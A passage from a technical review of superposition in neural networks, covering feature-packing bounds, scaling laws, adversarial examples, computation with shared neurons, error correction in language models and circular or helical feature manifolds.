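Here δ is the allowed probability that at least one reading is off by more than ε, and the activations contain no other noise. The width now grows in proportion to k instead of k².

A ReLU after the linear map does not change these growth rates. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied the readout of the toy model, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), for features that are either 0 or 1. They required only that the output be positive for exactly the active features. For random combinations, the readout can handle on the order of d/log n active features if the directions are well spread out. If it must handle every combination, the number falls to order √(d/log n) for random directions and √d for equiangular tight frames. Garg and colleagues likewise found that adding a bias and a nonlinear function to each probe does not greatly increase the number of features. ReLU can still reduce the average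 error considerably, as it did for two features in one dimension.

The table below compares the growth rates for a million features. The numbers omit all constants, so they show how width grows and are not estimates for a real network.

| Decoder | Inputs it must handle | Formula | Width for k = 10 | Width for k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation | All | k ln(n/k) | 115 | 312 |
| Linear, with or without ReLU | Typical ones | k ln n | 138 | 414 |
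| Linear, lower bound | All | (k²/ln k) ln(n/k) | 500 | 2,756 |
| Linear, sufficient width | All | k² ln n | 1,382 | 12,434 |

The constants can matter a great deal. For features that are 0 or 1, an error below 0.5 is enough to distinguish active from inactive features. With that tolerance and a 1 percent chance of failure, Vompa's formula requires 1,529 dimensions for k = 10, about 11 times the number in the table. By the same formula, a layer with 4,096 dimensions can handle 26 active features out of a million, or 19 out of a billion, so the number of dimensions needed depends much less on how many features are possible than on how many are active at once.

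It is unclear which row applies to a real network. A single neuron in the next layer resembles the linear readouts. Several layers together could do more, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out step-by-step sparse decoding. If trained transformers do this, they could pack features more densely than a standard sparse autoencoder can read, because the autoencoder's encoder takes only one step. These results also assume well-chosen directions, which training may not find.

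### Does superposition explain scaling laws?

In a language model's output layer, called the language-model head, the directions for different tokens must overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from a vector with 4,096 dimensions. That many directions cannot all be at right angles in a space that size. But to predict the next word, the model only has to give suitable tokens high scores, so the head is clear evidence of overlap without showing that the model can recover 128,000 separate feature values.

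Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that such overlap helps explain scaling laws, the regular way a language model's loss falls as the model grows. They trained a version of the toy model in which some features were more common than others, and used weight decay to control the amount of superposition.

With ordinary weight decay, the model represented only the most common features. Its loss was roughly proportional to the total frequency of the features it dropped, so the effect of extra width depended on the data. When the i-th most common feature had a frequency proportional to 1/i^a, with a above 1, the loss fell roughly as 1/d^(a−1), where d is the width. With other kinds of frequency distribution, the loss did not follow a power law.

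Liu and colleagues then reversed the weight decay so that it pushed every direction towards length one. The model now represented all the features, and its loss came from interference, which depends on the squared overlaps between directions. The squared overlaps average about 1/d, so the loss fell roughly as 1/d for a wide range of frequency distributions. When the distribution was very uneven (a above about 1.5), the rare features, which overlapped more, dominated the loss, and it fell faster than 1/d.

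To test the idea on language models, the researchers examined the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the language-model head as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent near 1, for which the toy model predicts a loss proportional to 1/d. They then fitted the measured losses with

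loss = C/d^a + constant

where the constant covers whatever does not depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of language itself. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. A similar estimate for the Chinchilla models, from an influential 2022 study of scaling, was 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are near the predicted value of 1, though slightly below it.

The overlap measurement is weaker evidence than the fit, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/d. The fit is imperfect evidence too, because larger models in these families are deeper as well as wider, and adding layers also reduces the loss. Liu and colleagues argue that the two effects should be of similar size in well-proportioned models, so that the total still falls like 1/d, but they did not measure the effects separately. Other theories also predict a loss proportional to 1/d, although Liu and colleagues think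 those apply mainly when a model is large relative to its data.

The study also treated tokens as the features, but a language model presumably represents many properties that are not tokens, such as the topic of a passage. Researchers usually look for these in intermediate layers, which the study did not measure. A more direct test would change only the width, or only the feature frequencies, and check whether the measured interference predicts the change in loss.

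### Does superposition explain adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed by a small amount to make a network give a wrong answer. For example, a classifier might label a picture of a truck as a car after imperceptible changes to its pixels. Superposition may explain why such small changes work, because an attacker can choose a change that makes the interference between features add up.

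Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial attacks rose with superposition in their toy models. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment with 30 models that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. They varied how rare the features were, which changed how much superposition the models used. Under the kind of attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, the number of represented features per dimension had a correlation of 0.99 with vulnerability. Under another kind, vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

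Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse direction by training toy models on attacked inputs. These models became more robust and represented fewer features per dimension.

Stevinson and colleagues worked out which attack should succeed. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the network has to name the class with the most evidence. The network first compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes. To turn class A into class B, the best small attack changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to

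wᵢ · (w_B − w_A)

Suppose five classes form a pentagon, numbered in order around it, and the attacker wants to change the network's answer from class 1 to class 2. The formula gives −0.69 for class 1 and +0.69 for class 2, but +1.12 for class 3 and −1.12 for class 5. The attack therefore works mainly by changing the evidence for classes 3 and 5, which seem irrelevant. If the changes are small enough, class 1 still has the most evidence, so the network's new answer is wrong.

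Attacks found by a standard search method closely matched the formula, with cosine similarities of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. The theory also explains why an attack designed for one network often fools another. When correlations in the data forced separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement of directions, 98 percent of attacks transferred. With uncorrelated data, the arrangements varied and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, its class directions were at right angles and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

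The evidence from realistic image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. For each successful attack, they compared the actual changes in uninvolved classes' scores with the changes the overlaps predicted. For example, an attack that changed the model's answer from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

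Increasing weight decay had a similar effect without a narrow layer. The number of dimensions that the activations effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These correlations concern the form of an attack, not how easily it succeeds. Shi and colleagues report that the vision transformers' resistance to attack stayed low and roughly constant as the width of the narrow layer changed. Overlap between the class directions therefore seems to affect the form of attacks on these networks without being necessary for them, although features in earlier layers might also overlap. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability.

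Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18, a common image classifier, so they used the error of sparse autoencoders as a proxy. With the same number of active latents, the autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately for versions of ResNet18 trained to be robust than for the ordinary one. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition because they could not think of another cause. Another possible cause is that robust training removes small, irregular variations from the activations, which would also make them easier to rebuild.

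In the last part of the network, strong attacks also activated 2.8 times as many latents as clean images did. One would expect this if attacks exploit interference, but other unusual images might have the same effect.

Bereska and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, got a different result with another proxy. They estimated the effective number of features from how evenly activity is spread over an autoencoder's latents, and in some networks this number rose with robustness. To settle whether overlap affects robustness, researchers would need to reduce overlap in a trained network of fixed width without harming its performance, and then attack the network. Shi and colleagues found no method that reduces overlap in this way.

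### Has anyone counted the features?

No one appears to have directly counted more recoverable features than dimensions in the middle of a trained language model. In a September 2026 review of the field, Shi and colleagues propose a measure called the packing degree, which is the largest number of overlapping features that one decoder can recover to a chosen accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 would be direct evidence of superposition, but they found no reported value for any of the trained networks in their review.

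Features can be counted in the small autoencoder that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text, because they are known. With 800 dimensions, it recovered 4,595 words, or nearly six per dimension. The input layer of a language model also passes the test, but trivially. It assigns a vector to each of tens of thousands of tokens, and a lookup table can recover the token from the vector. Each vector contains only one token, so there is no interference to overcome.

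The other evidence from language models is indirect. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to both compound words and unrelated phrases, but they acknowledged that a proof by counting would require finding more features than neurons. Their 21 phrases are far too few. Sparse autoencoders often have many times more latents than the layer has dimensions, but researchers choose the number of latents before training.

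To show by counting that a layer represents more features than its d dimensions, researchers need a list of more than d properties, evidence that the model represents each one, and a single decoder that recovers them all on the same data. Othello-GPT's features are unusually well known, but the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" for 64 squares give only 192 features, fewer than the 512 dimensions of its residual stream. For a language model with 4,096 dimensions, researchers would need more than 4,096 labelled properties that can occur together. If a decoder recovered fewer than 4,096 of them, superposition would still be possible, because a better decoder might recover more and the list might omit features that the model represents.

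## Can a network compute with features that share neurons?

A layer that stores features only has to let later layers read back the values it received. A layer that computes has to produce a feature that its input did not already supply. For example, a Pythia model may represent both "the last word was *social*" and "this word is *security*", but the compound-word feature "social security" should be active only when both of these features are active. No weighted sum of the two values can do this, because a sum that is zero when either word occurs alone is also zero when both occur. The layer needs a nonlinear function, which the neurons supply in an MLP layer.

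If every new feature needed its own neuron, a layer with d neurons could compute at most d new features, even if the residual stream could store more. Computation in superposition would remove this limit by letting a layer compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

### Absolute values with too few neurons

In an early example, Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to output the absolute value of each of 100 features, whose values ranged from −1 to 1. Two neurons can do this exactly for one feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the network's 40 neurons were enough to compute 20 features exactly. The network used each neuron for a single feature when features were often active, but when they were rarely active, it used neurons for several features at once and approximated the absolute values of more features than it had neurons.

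In one pattern the researchers traced, two features share a neuron unequally. Suppose the neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂), and the network multiplies the result by 0.5 for the first output and by 2 for the second. If only the second feature is active, with value −1, the neuron's activation is 0.5. The second output is then correctly 1, but the first is 0.25 instead of zero. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the first output is correct but the second is 4 instead of zero.

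Another neuron, active when x₁ is positive, cancels this large error by lowering the second output by, say, 5. The total is now −1, which a ReLU at the output turns into zero. The cancellation fails when both features are active. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the second output is 2 × 2.5 − 5 = 0, although it should be 1. Such cases are uncommon if the features are rare.

It is hard to measure how much the network gained by sharing neurons. Making the features rarer also changes the task, so the losses before and after are not comparable.

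### Computing every pairwise AND

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how much a layer's computations can share neurons. The layer takes n features, each either 0 or 1, and must compute the AND of every pair. A single neuron can compute one AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would require about 500,000 neurons.

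Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random group of features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. The neuron is active whenever at least two features in its group are, but its activation does not show which ones. To read the AND of a particular pair, one averages all the neurons whose groups contain both features. These neurons are all active when both features are, but few of them should be active when some other pair is.

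A small case has eight features, A to H, and 14 neurons. The groups here are hand-picked, not random:

ABCD, EFGH, ABEF, CDGH, ACEG, BDFH, ADEH, BCFG, ACFH, BDEG, ABGH, CDEF, ADFG, BCEH

Any two features appear together in exactly three groups, and any three features in exactly one. To read "A and B", one averages the neurons ABCD, ABEF and ABGH:

| Active features | ABCD | ABEF | ABGH | Average |
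|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C, D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C, E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4/3 |

When two features are active, the reading is 1 for the correct pair and at most 1/3 for every other pair. A threshold of 1/2 therefore gives the right answer for all 28 pairs, twice as many as there are neurons. With three active features, the reading for a wrong pair can reach 2/3, so the same threshold fails.

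Random groups work better as the layer gets wider. Hänni and colleagues connect each feature to each neuron with probability (log n)²/√d. A pair of features then shares about (log n)⁴ neurons. Another feature connects to only a fraction (log n)²/√d of those neurons, and this fraction shrinks as d grows. For a fixed number k of active features, a width of order (log n)⁸/ε² keeps every reading within ε of the correct value.

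This grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but Shi and colleagues point out that (log₂ n)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features, even before multiplying by 1/ε². A million features form about 500 billion pairs, so the saving is real, but we can infer little from it about layers of a practical size.

The calculation also assumes that each feature has its own input. If the features already overlap in the residual stream, the neurons receive interference along with each feature, and the required width rises to order √n/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

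The same method extends to other logical functions. Changing the bias to −2 and connecting features to neurons more densely gives the AND of any three features. Many other functions are weighted sums of features and their ANDs. For example, "A or B" equals A + B − (A and B), and "exactly one of A and B" equals A + B − 2(A and B). A linear readout of the features and their ANDs can therefore compute these functions.

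### Keeping errors from building up

Each layer of a deep network computes with the results of earlier layers, including their errors. In the small case above, the value computed for an inactive pair can be 1/3 instead of 0. If a neuron in the next layer adds four such values and subtracts 1, its activation is 1/3, even though all four inputs should have been 0.

One could clean up each reading r separately by computing

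3 × ReLU(r − 1/3) − 3 × ReLU(r − 2/3)

This turns any value up to 1/3 into 0 and any value from 2/3 upwards into 1. But it takes two neurons per feature, which would lose the benefit of sharing neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead describe an error-correction layer whose neurons are also shared. It receives features with a small amount of interference and outputs them with less. A layer of d neurons can handle up to about d^1.5 features.

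A network can follow a logical circuit through many steps by alternating AND layers with correction layers. If the circuit handles n features per step and at most k are active at any step, the network needs two layers per step and a width of order n^(2/3) × k², again ignoring logarithmic factors. The result holds for all but a negligible fraction of such inputs. Shi and colleagues caution that the published argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

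Correction only works if the readings are already close to 0 or 1. A linear probe can classify a feature perfectly even when its readings are 0.001 for active and −0.001 for inactive. If active and inactive readings can be arbitrarily close together, no ReLU layer can map them all to 1 and 0, because a small change in its input cannot produce an abrupt jump in its output. Hänni and colleagues therefore require every reading to be within ε of the true value, a stricter standard than most probing studies use.

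### How many features can a layer compute?

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that computing features takes far more neurons than representing them. If only a few of N features are active at once, about log N dimensions are enough to represent them. But a network that can compute any chosen list of N pairwise ANDs needs at least order √(N log N) neurons. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that does it with order √N × log N, so the lower bound is nearly tight. The table omits all constants:

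| Features N | Representing them: ln N | Computing them, at least: √(N ln N) | Computing them, sufficient: √N × ln N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 14 | 3,700 | 13,800 |
| 1 billion | 21 | 144,000 | 655,000 |

The lower bound comes from counting. A fixed architecture can compute different lists of ANDs only if its weights differ, so it must have at least as many possible weight settings as there are lists. A million ANDs can appear in a million factorial orders, and specifying one order takes about 18.5 million bits. For N ANDs, the number of bits grows like N log N. A layer that connects d neurons to d others has d² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the number of layers is fixed, d² must be at least of order N log N.

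The bound implies that d neurons can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features, whereas the number they can represent grows exponentially with d. Adler and Shavit conclude that a network's parameter count is a good guide to how many features it can compute.

The lower bound applies to an architecture that must handle every possible list, so a particular list may need fewer neurons. It also assumes that the order of the outputs matters. Without this assumption, Adler and Shavit could prove only a weaker bound. The bound holds even when only two inputs are active at a time, and even if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction, below one half, of the inputs that make one of the listed ANDs true.

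The construction's width in the table assumes at most two active inputs, which is a more restrictive condition. For k active inputs, the number of neurons grows by a factor of order k × 2^k × log n. At k = 10, k × 2^k alone is 10,240, so the construction would be impractical for a layer with dozens of active features.

Hänni and colleagues' AND layer computes about n²/2 ANDs with far fewer than n neurons. This does not break the lower bound, because the layer always computes the ANDs of all pairs, so its neurons do not have to encode a choice. The readout weights encode the choice instead. In the case with eight features, the 14 neurons are the same whichever ANDs one wants, and the averaging weights select them. Those weights belong to the next layer, so the neuron count does not include them.

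Adler and Shavit's construction assigns a random group of neurons to each output rather than to each input. To compute "A and B", the network sends both A and B to that output's group, where each adds 1 and the bias subtracts 1. This works well for features that contribute to few outputs. A feature that contributes to very many would activate too many groups, so the construction handles such features with a method closer to Hänni and colleagues'. The construction also removes all the remaining noise at each step, which allows any number of steps in a row.

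### Does training find shared circuits?

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. In the best-known test so far, which led to a dispute, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 rarely active features. Their paper, *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, called this task compressed computation and designed it to test a method for splitting a network's weights into components.

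The obvious solution gives one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the rest. For an active feature with a value spread evenly between −1 and 1, ignoring it produces an average squared error of 1/6. Half the features are ignored, so the average error across all features is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network did better, which suggested that it was computing more than 50 ReLUs. Braun and colleagues were cautious about this reading, suspecting that the solution depended less on sparsity than a solution using computation in superposition should.

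Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The network placed the 100 features along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and its target was x + ReLU(x). The residual stream was supposed to supply the x. But random directions overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03, so the stream also mixed a little of every other feature into each output. To correct for this, the neurons had to fit

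ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M contains the overlaps. The task therefore included a linear part that nobody had intended.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with M also lost its advantage as soon as they removed M and continued training, so the mixing had not only helped training find a good solution. When they replaced M with random matrices, the loss fell as the typical size of the entries grew to about 0.03, then rose as they grew further. The neurons mostly read from and wrote to the 50 directions in which M had positive eigenvalues.

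It is still partly unclear how the network exploits M. The researchers built weights by hand from M alone, and these beat the obvious solution, but by less than the trained network did. The 0.083 figure is the error for a task without mixing, so it is not an exact baseline for the task with M. Still, the advantage disappears at M = 0, which is strong evidence that the original network did not compute 100 ReLUs in superposition.

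### A different loss function

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, so that the target was ReLU(x). With the usual squared error, the trained network again handled half the features and ignored the rest. They then trained it on the fourth power of the error, and it handled all 100 features about equally well.

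An invented example shows why the exponent matters. Suppose one feature is active with value 1. A network that ignores half the features makes an error of 1 if the active feature is one it ignores and no error otherwise, so its average loss is 0.5 with either exponent. A network that shares neurons might miss the active feature by 0.2 and wrongly add 0.1 to each of 50 other outputs. Its squared errors add up to 0.54, slightly worse than ignoring half the features. The fourth powers of its errors add up to less than 0.007, because raising small errors to the fourth power shrinks them much more than squaring does.

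The trained network used a simple code. Each feature connected to between five and seven neurons with large positive weights, around 0.34, and to the rest with weights close to zero. Each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers placed one feature's activations on a second feature's neurons, the second feature was the strongest output in every pair they tested. The set of active neurons therefore identifies a feature, and their exact activations matter little.

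They could also rebuild the network from the code and just three numbers: one for the large weights, one for the small weights and one for the scale of the output. This version had 1.13 times the loss of the trained network, compared with 28 times for a network that ignored half the features. A network built from a code they designed themselves did about as well, so the low loss did not depend on the particular groups produced by training.

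When a single feature is active, the network's output for it is only about 81 percent of the correct value, because scaling down all outputs also scales down the interference from sharing neurons. The code resembles the random groups in Hänni and colleagues' construction, but this network computes a separate function of each input instead of combining inputs, and it has only one layer and no error correction.

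*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports a similar difference between the two losses in 400 small networks, based on how much features interfere with each other under the best linear readout. After training with squared error, the interference was 19 to 32 times the minimum possible for that many features and neurons. After training with the fourth power of the error, it was within 0.02 percent of the minimum. A random arrangement of features also comes within 0.05 percent of the minimum, so the low value does not show that training found an especially efficient arrangement.

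Language models train with cross-entropy, not with either of these losses. *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) studies a toy network that is closer to their situation. The network receives a few tokens with different strengths, from a vocabulary much larger than the number of dimensions in its residual stream, and must give all of them the same probability. Its loss differs from cross-entropy only by a constant that training cannot change.

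This network also learned to assign each token a small group of neurons. It behaves like a Bloom filter, a data structure that records which items are in a set by marking several positions for each. Suppose one token has neurons 1, 4 and 7, and another has 2, 4 and 9. When both are present, the hidden layer marks 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9. Neuron 4 is at about the same level as the others, even though both tokens activate it. The network then gives high probability to every token whose neurons are all marked. A third token with neurons 1, 2 and 9 would be a false positive, and the trained network made mistakes of this kind. Gibson could not fully explain how the network makes these probabilities so nearly equal.

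Results on tasks that combine inputs are more mixed. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on lists of ANDs and found signs that the networks use a group of neurons for each output, as Adler and Shavit had proposed. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute all pairwise ANDs and reported dense circuits, unlike the sparse connections in Hänni and colleagues' design. *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* describes a network that uses shared neurons to recognise valid pairs of first and last names. A trained network only partly used the same mechanism.

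### Functions that random networks make readable

A layer can also make ANDs readable without having learned any of them, as in the earlier example of a probe for "in French and about cooking". Hänni and colleagues proved that sufficiently wide ReLU layers with random weights and no biases do this with high probability, as long as few features are active at once.

To read "A and B" from such a layer, we split the neurons into those whose weights for A and B have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs. The reading is the average activation of the same-sign group minus that of the opposite-sign group, multiplied by a constant.

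Suppose the weights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. If only A is active, the sign of the weight for B makes no difference, so the average activation is 0.40 in both groups and the reading is zero. If A and B are both active, their weights reinforce each other in the same-sign group and partly cancel in the opposite-sign group. The averages are then 0.80 and 0.33, and dividing their difference by 0.47 gives a reading of 1. Individual neurons vary widely, but the average becomes more accurate as the layer gets wider.

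This may explain why Marks (2024) found that linear probes could read "exactly one of A and B" from language models for seemingly arbitrary pairs of concepts. The finding was puzzling because models seem unlikely to learn so many useless combinations. If random weights already make "A and B" readable, and A and B are readable too, a linear probe can combine all three into "exactly one of A and B".

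A successful probe for a combination of features is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to compute it. Running the same probe on a network with random weights gives a baseline. Hänni and colleagues warn that the latents of sparse autoencoders may also correspond to functions that are readable but unused.

### Signs of error correction in language models

Nobody has yet traced computation in superposition through a full-scale language model, but researchers have tested a prediction of the theory. A model that corrects errors should suppress small random disturbances of its activations while still reacting to genuine features. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

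The researchers rotated the residual stream at an early layer towards a chosen direction, increasing the angle in steps, and measured how much the stream changed near the output. Small rotations had little effect. They then found the angle at which the effect passed a threshold, both for single directions and for mixtures of two. They used differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", as candidate features.

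If only the size of a disturbance matters, mixtures should reach the threshold as easily as single directions, after adjusting for differences in sensitivity between the two. If the model reacts specifically to features, mixtures should need a larger push. The researchers expressed this difference as an exponent, which is 2 in the first case and larger in the second. An exponent of 2 cannot favour more than d directions at once, so it would not fit a model that corrects errors for more features than dimensions.

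In Gemma 2 9B, the median exponent was 2.30 for the differences between matched prompts and 2.19 for the most active latents of a sparse autoencoder. It was 2.02 for random directions and for differences between unrelated texts. The results for matched prompts were similar in the other five models.

The effect is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, an exponent of 2.3 means an even mixture needs a push only about 5 percent larger than either direction alone. In a toy network that corrects errors for known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, which means a push 12 to 15 percent larger. The exponent fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the researchers used directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones. If the candidate directions in language models are also only approximately right, the effect might be larger along the true features.

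Other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. For instance, the activations of normal text may lie close to a curved surface, and the model may push disturbed activations back towards it without treating each feature separately. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for the directions with the highest exponents and found that these did not otherwise behave like features.

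## Are some features more than one direction?

In the examples so far, each feature has one direction and its strength is a single number. Some properties are hard to fit into this scheme. The days of the week form a cycle, for instance, and placing them in order along a line puts Sunday and Monday at opposite ends, even though they are neighbours. Researchers have found that trained networks arrange the values of such properties along circles, helices and other curves in activation space. These curves are called feature manifolds.

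### When is a feature really two-dimensional?

A network might represent a city's latitude along one direction and its longitude along another. It would be simpler to count these as two features than as one two-dimensional feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed a definition that excludes such cases. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are, or never active together, like features for two breeds of dog. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible.

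Suppose we plot a feature's values for many inputs as points in a plane. If the points fill a square, knowing a point's horizontal coordinate does not help predict its vertical one, so the feature splits into two independent parts. If the points form a cross, each lies on one arm or the other, so the feature splits into two parts that never occur together. A ring cannot be split in either way. Its coordinates are not independent however the ring is rotated, because on a ring of radius 1, a point with a horizontal coordinate of 1 must have a vertical coordinate of 0. It also cannot be split like the cross, because no straight line contains more than a small part of the ring.

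Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measure how closely each condition holds. Their separability index measures how much information one part gives about the other (their mutual information), taking the smallest value over all rotations. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. Both indices are statistical, so they cannot show whether the network uses the feature.

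### Days and months on circles

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They expected an autoencoder to use a different latent for each part of a circle, because training penalises it for each latent it activates and this way it activates fewer at once. Latents for neighbouring parts should have similar directions, so the researchers grouped latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes.

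In one group from GPT-2, the days of the week formed a circle in the right order. The months did the same in another group, and the years of the 20th century in a third. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score that combined the two indices. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The researchers found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and did not know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

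To find out whether models use the circles, they wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is":

| Model | Correct answers about days | Correct answers about months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Random guessing would get about 7 days and 12 months right. GPT-2 therefore has the circles but cannot do these calculations.

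In the two larger models, the researchers fitted a plane in which the activations at the names of the days formed a circle. They then moved a prompt's point to a different day's position in the plane and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the model towards the answer for the new day almost as much as copying in the whole activation vector from a prompt about that day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt. When they moved the point to places in the plane that no day occupies, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle around the circle.

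The researchers had fitted this plane to the same kind of prompt, so they also tested the plane they had found with the autoencoder. They measured the old answer's score minus the new answer's, so a lower number means a more successful edit. At layer 8 of Mistral, the difference was −2.58 for the fitted plane and −2.01 for the autoencoder's. When they reused both planes at layer 6, the autoencoder's still worked (−2.32) but the fitted one did not (0.03).

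### Why a circle suits the days of the week

Adding days is addition modulo 7, like moving around a clock with seven hours. If the days are numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday and placed around a circle of radius 1 at steps of 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees, Saturday is at 257.1 degrees. Adding four days turns it another 205.7 degrees, to 462.9, which is the same position as 102.9 degrees, or Wednesday. Passing Sunday takes no extra step. Adding a fixed number of days is always the same rotation, so a single matrix can carry it out. To read the answer, the network can take the dot product of the result with each day's point, which gives 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and less for the other days.

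On a line, Saturday plus four days is 5 + 4 = 9, which is not a day. The network has to detect that the sum s is 7 or more and subtract 7. Two neurons can do this for whole numbers:

s − 7 × ReLU(s − 6) + 7 × ReLU(s − 7)

This turns 9 into 2, which is Wednesday. But the result has to drop from 6 to 0 as the sum goes from 6 to 7, so a small error there can produce an unrelated day. If the sum is 6.5, the formula gives 3, which is Thursday. On the circle, the same error leaves the point halfway between Sunday and Monday.

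The circle does not make everything linear, because the number of days to add also varies. If a and b are the two angles, the horizontal coordinate of the answer is

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

The right-hand side multiplies values from different inputs, which no linear map can do. Small transformers trained only on modular addition also learn circles, so circles seem to suit modular addition itself and not only calendar concepts.

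### Helices for ordinary addition

Ordinary numbers do not repeat, but their digits do. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent whole numbers with a mixture of a line and several circles. They describe the number a with nine values: a itself, plus

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

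A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so they call this shape, a line combined with four circles, a generalised helix. Each circle repeats every T numbers, where T is its period. In 37 + 45, for example, seven tenths of a turn plus five tenths on the circle for T = 10 makes one full turn and two tenths, which gives the last digit of 82. On the circle for T = 100, the answer is at 82 hundredths of a turn. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart there but 36 degrees apart on the circle for T = 10, so the smaller periods help to tell them apart. All four circles put 82 and 182 in the same place, so only the line separates them.

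To test the description, the researchers gave GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number. They replaced that number's activation vector with one for the right number and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. Using the model's real vector raised it by 8.34 at the best layer. A vector built from the nine helix values raised it by 7.21, one built from the nine directions in which the activations varied most raised it by 6.13, and one built from a polynomial of the same size raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so having nine free values does not by itself explain the helix's result.

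The helix captures only part of how the model represents a number. It did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation when the model had to multiply by 1.5 (5.16 versus 6.65), divide by 5, or solve x − a = 0.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced how GPT-J uses the helices. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into an answer. They suspect that the middle step uses trigonometric identities like the one for cos(a + b), but they could not isolate that calculation. The helix for the sum had a weaker causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which may use a somewhat different method.

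### Counting characters to break lines

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, and a model that continues such a text has to predict where each line ends. The model isn't given the length of each token, so it has to learn to count characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one prompt, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the last line has reached 42 when the name of a chemical element comes next. "Tin" would fit on the line, but if the element is aluminum, the model should start a new line because the word would exceed the limit.

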